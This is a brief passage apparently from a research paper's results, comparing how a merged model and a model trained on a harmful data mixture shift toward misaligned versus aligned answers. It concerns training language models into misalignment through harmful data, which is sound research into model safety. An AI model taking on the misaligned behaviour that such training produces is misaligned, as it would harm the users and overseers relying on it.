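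The aligned answers also became more likely, by 62.1 in the merged model and 83.9 in the model trained on the harmful mixture. The difference between misaligned and aligned answers therefore changed more in the merged model (by 53.5) than in the model trained on the mixture (by 44.3), which reverses the ranking of the two models.
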